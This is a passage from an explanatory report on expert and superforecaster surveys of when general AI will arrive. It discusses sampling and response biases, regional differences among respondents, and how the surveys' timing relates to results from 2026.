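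Surveys of published authors probably include too few of these company researchers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts considers them underrepresented in its sample, because leading companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. If company researchers expect general AI sooner, the surveys' forecast dates are later than they would be in a sample of everyone who works on AI.

Low response rates could bias the results in either direction. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in its invitations. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates and detected no large bias, but they could not compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees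 from North America, so the mix of countries in a sample can also change its result.

Most superforecasters don't build AI for a living, so their forecasts are a useful comparison. In 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', and they gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100. This makes it unlikely that experts choose dates around mid-century mainly to promote their own field. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years, and their agreement with the experts is not fully independent evidence because they read many of the same reports.

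All the large surveys also predate the most striking results of 2026. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. The institute's panel finished in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann proof. Among the 264 panelists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the average rating had already risen modestly for both experts and superforecasters, with a larger rise among the superforecasters.
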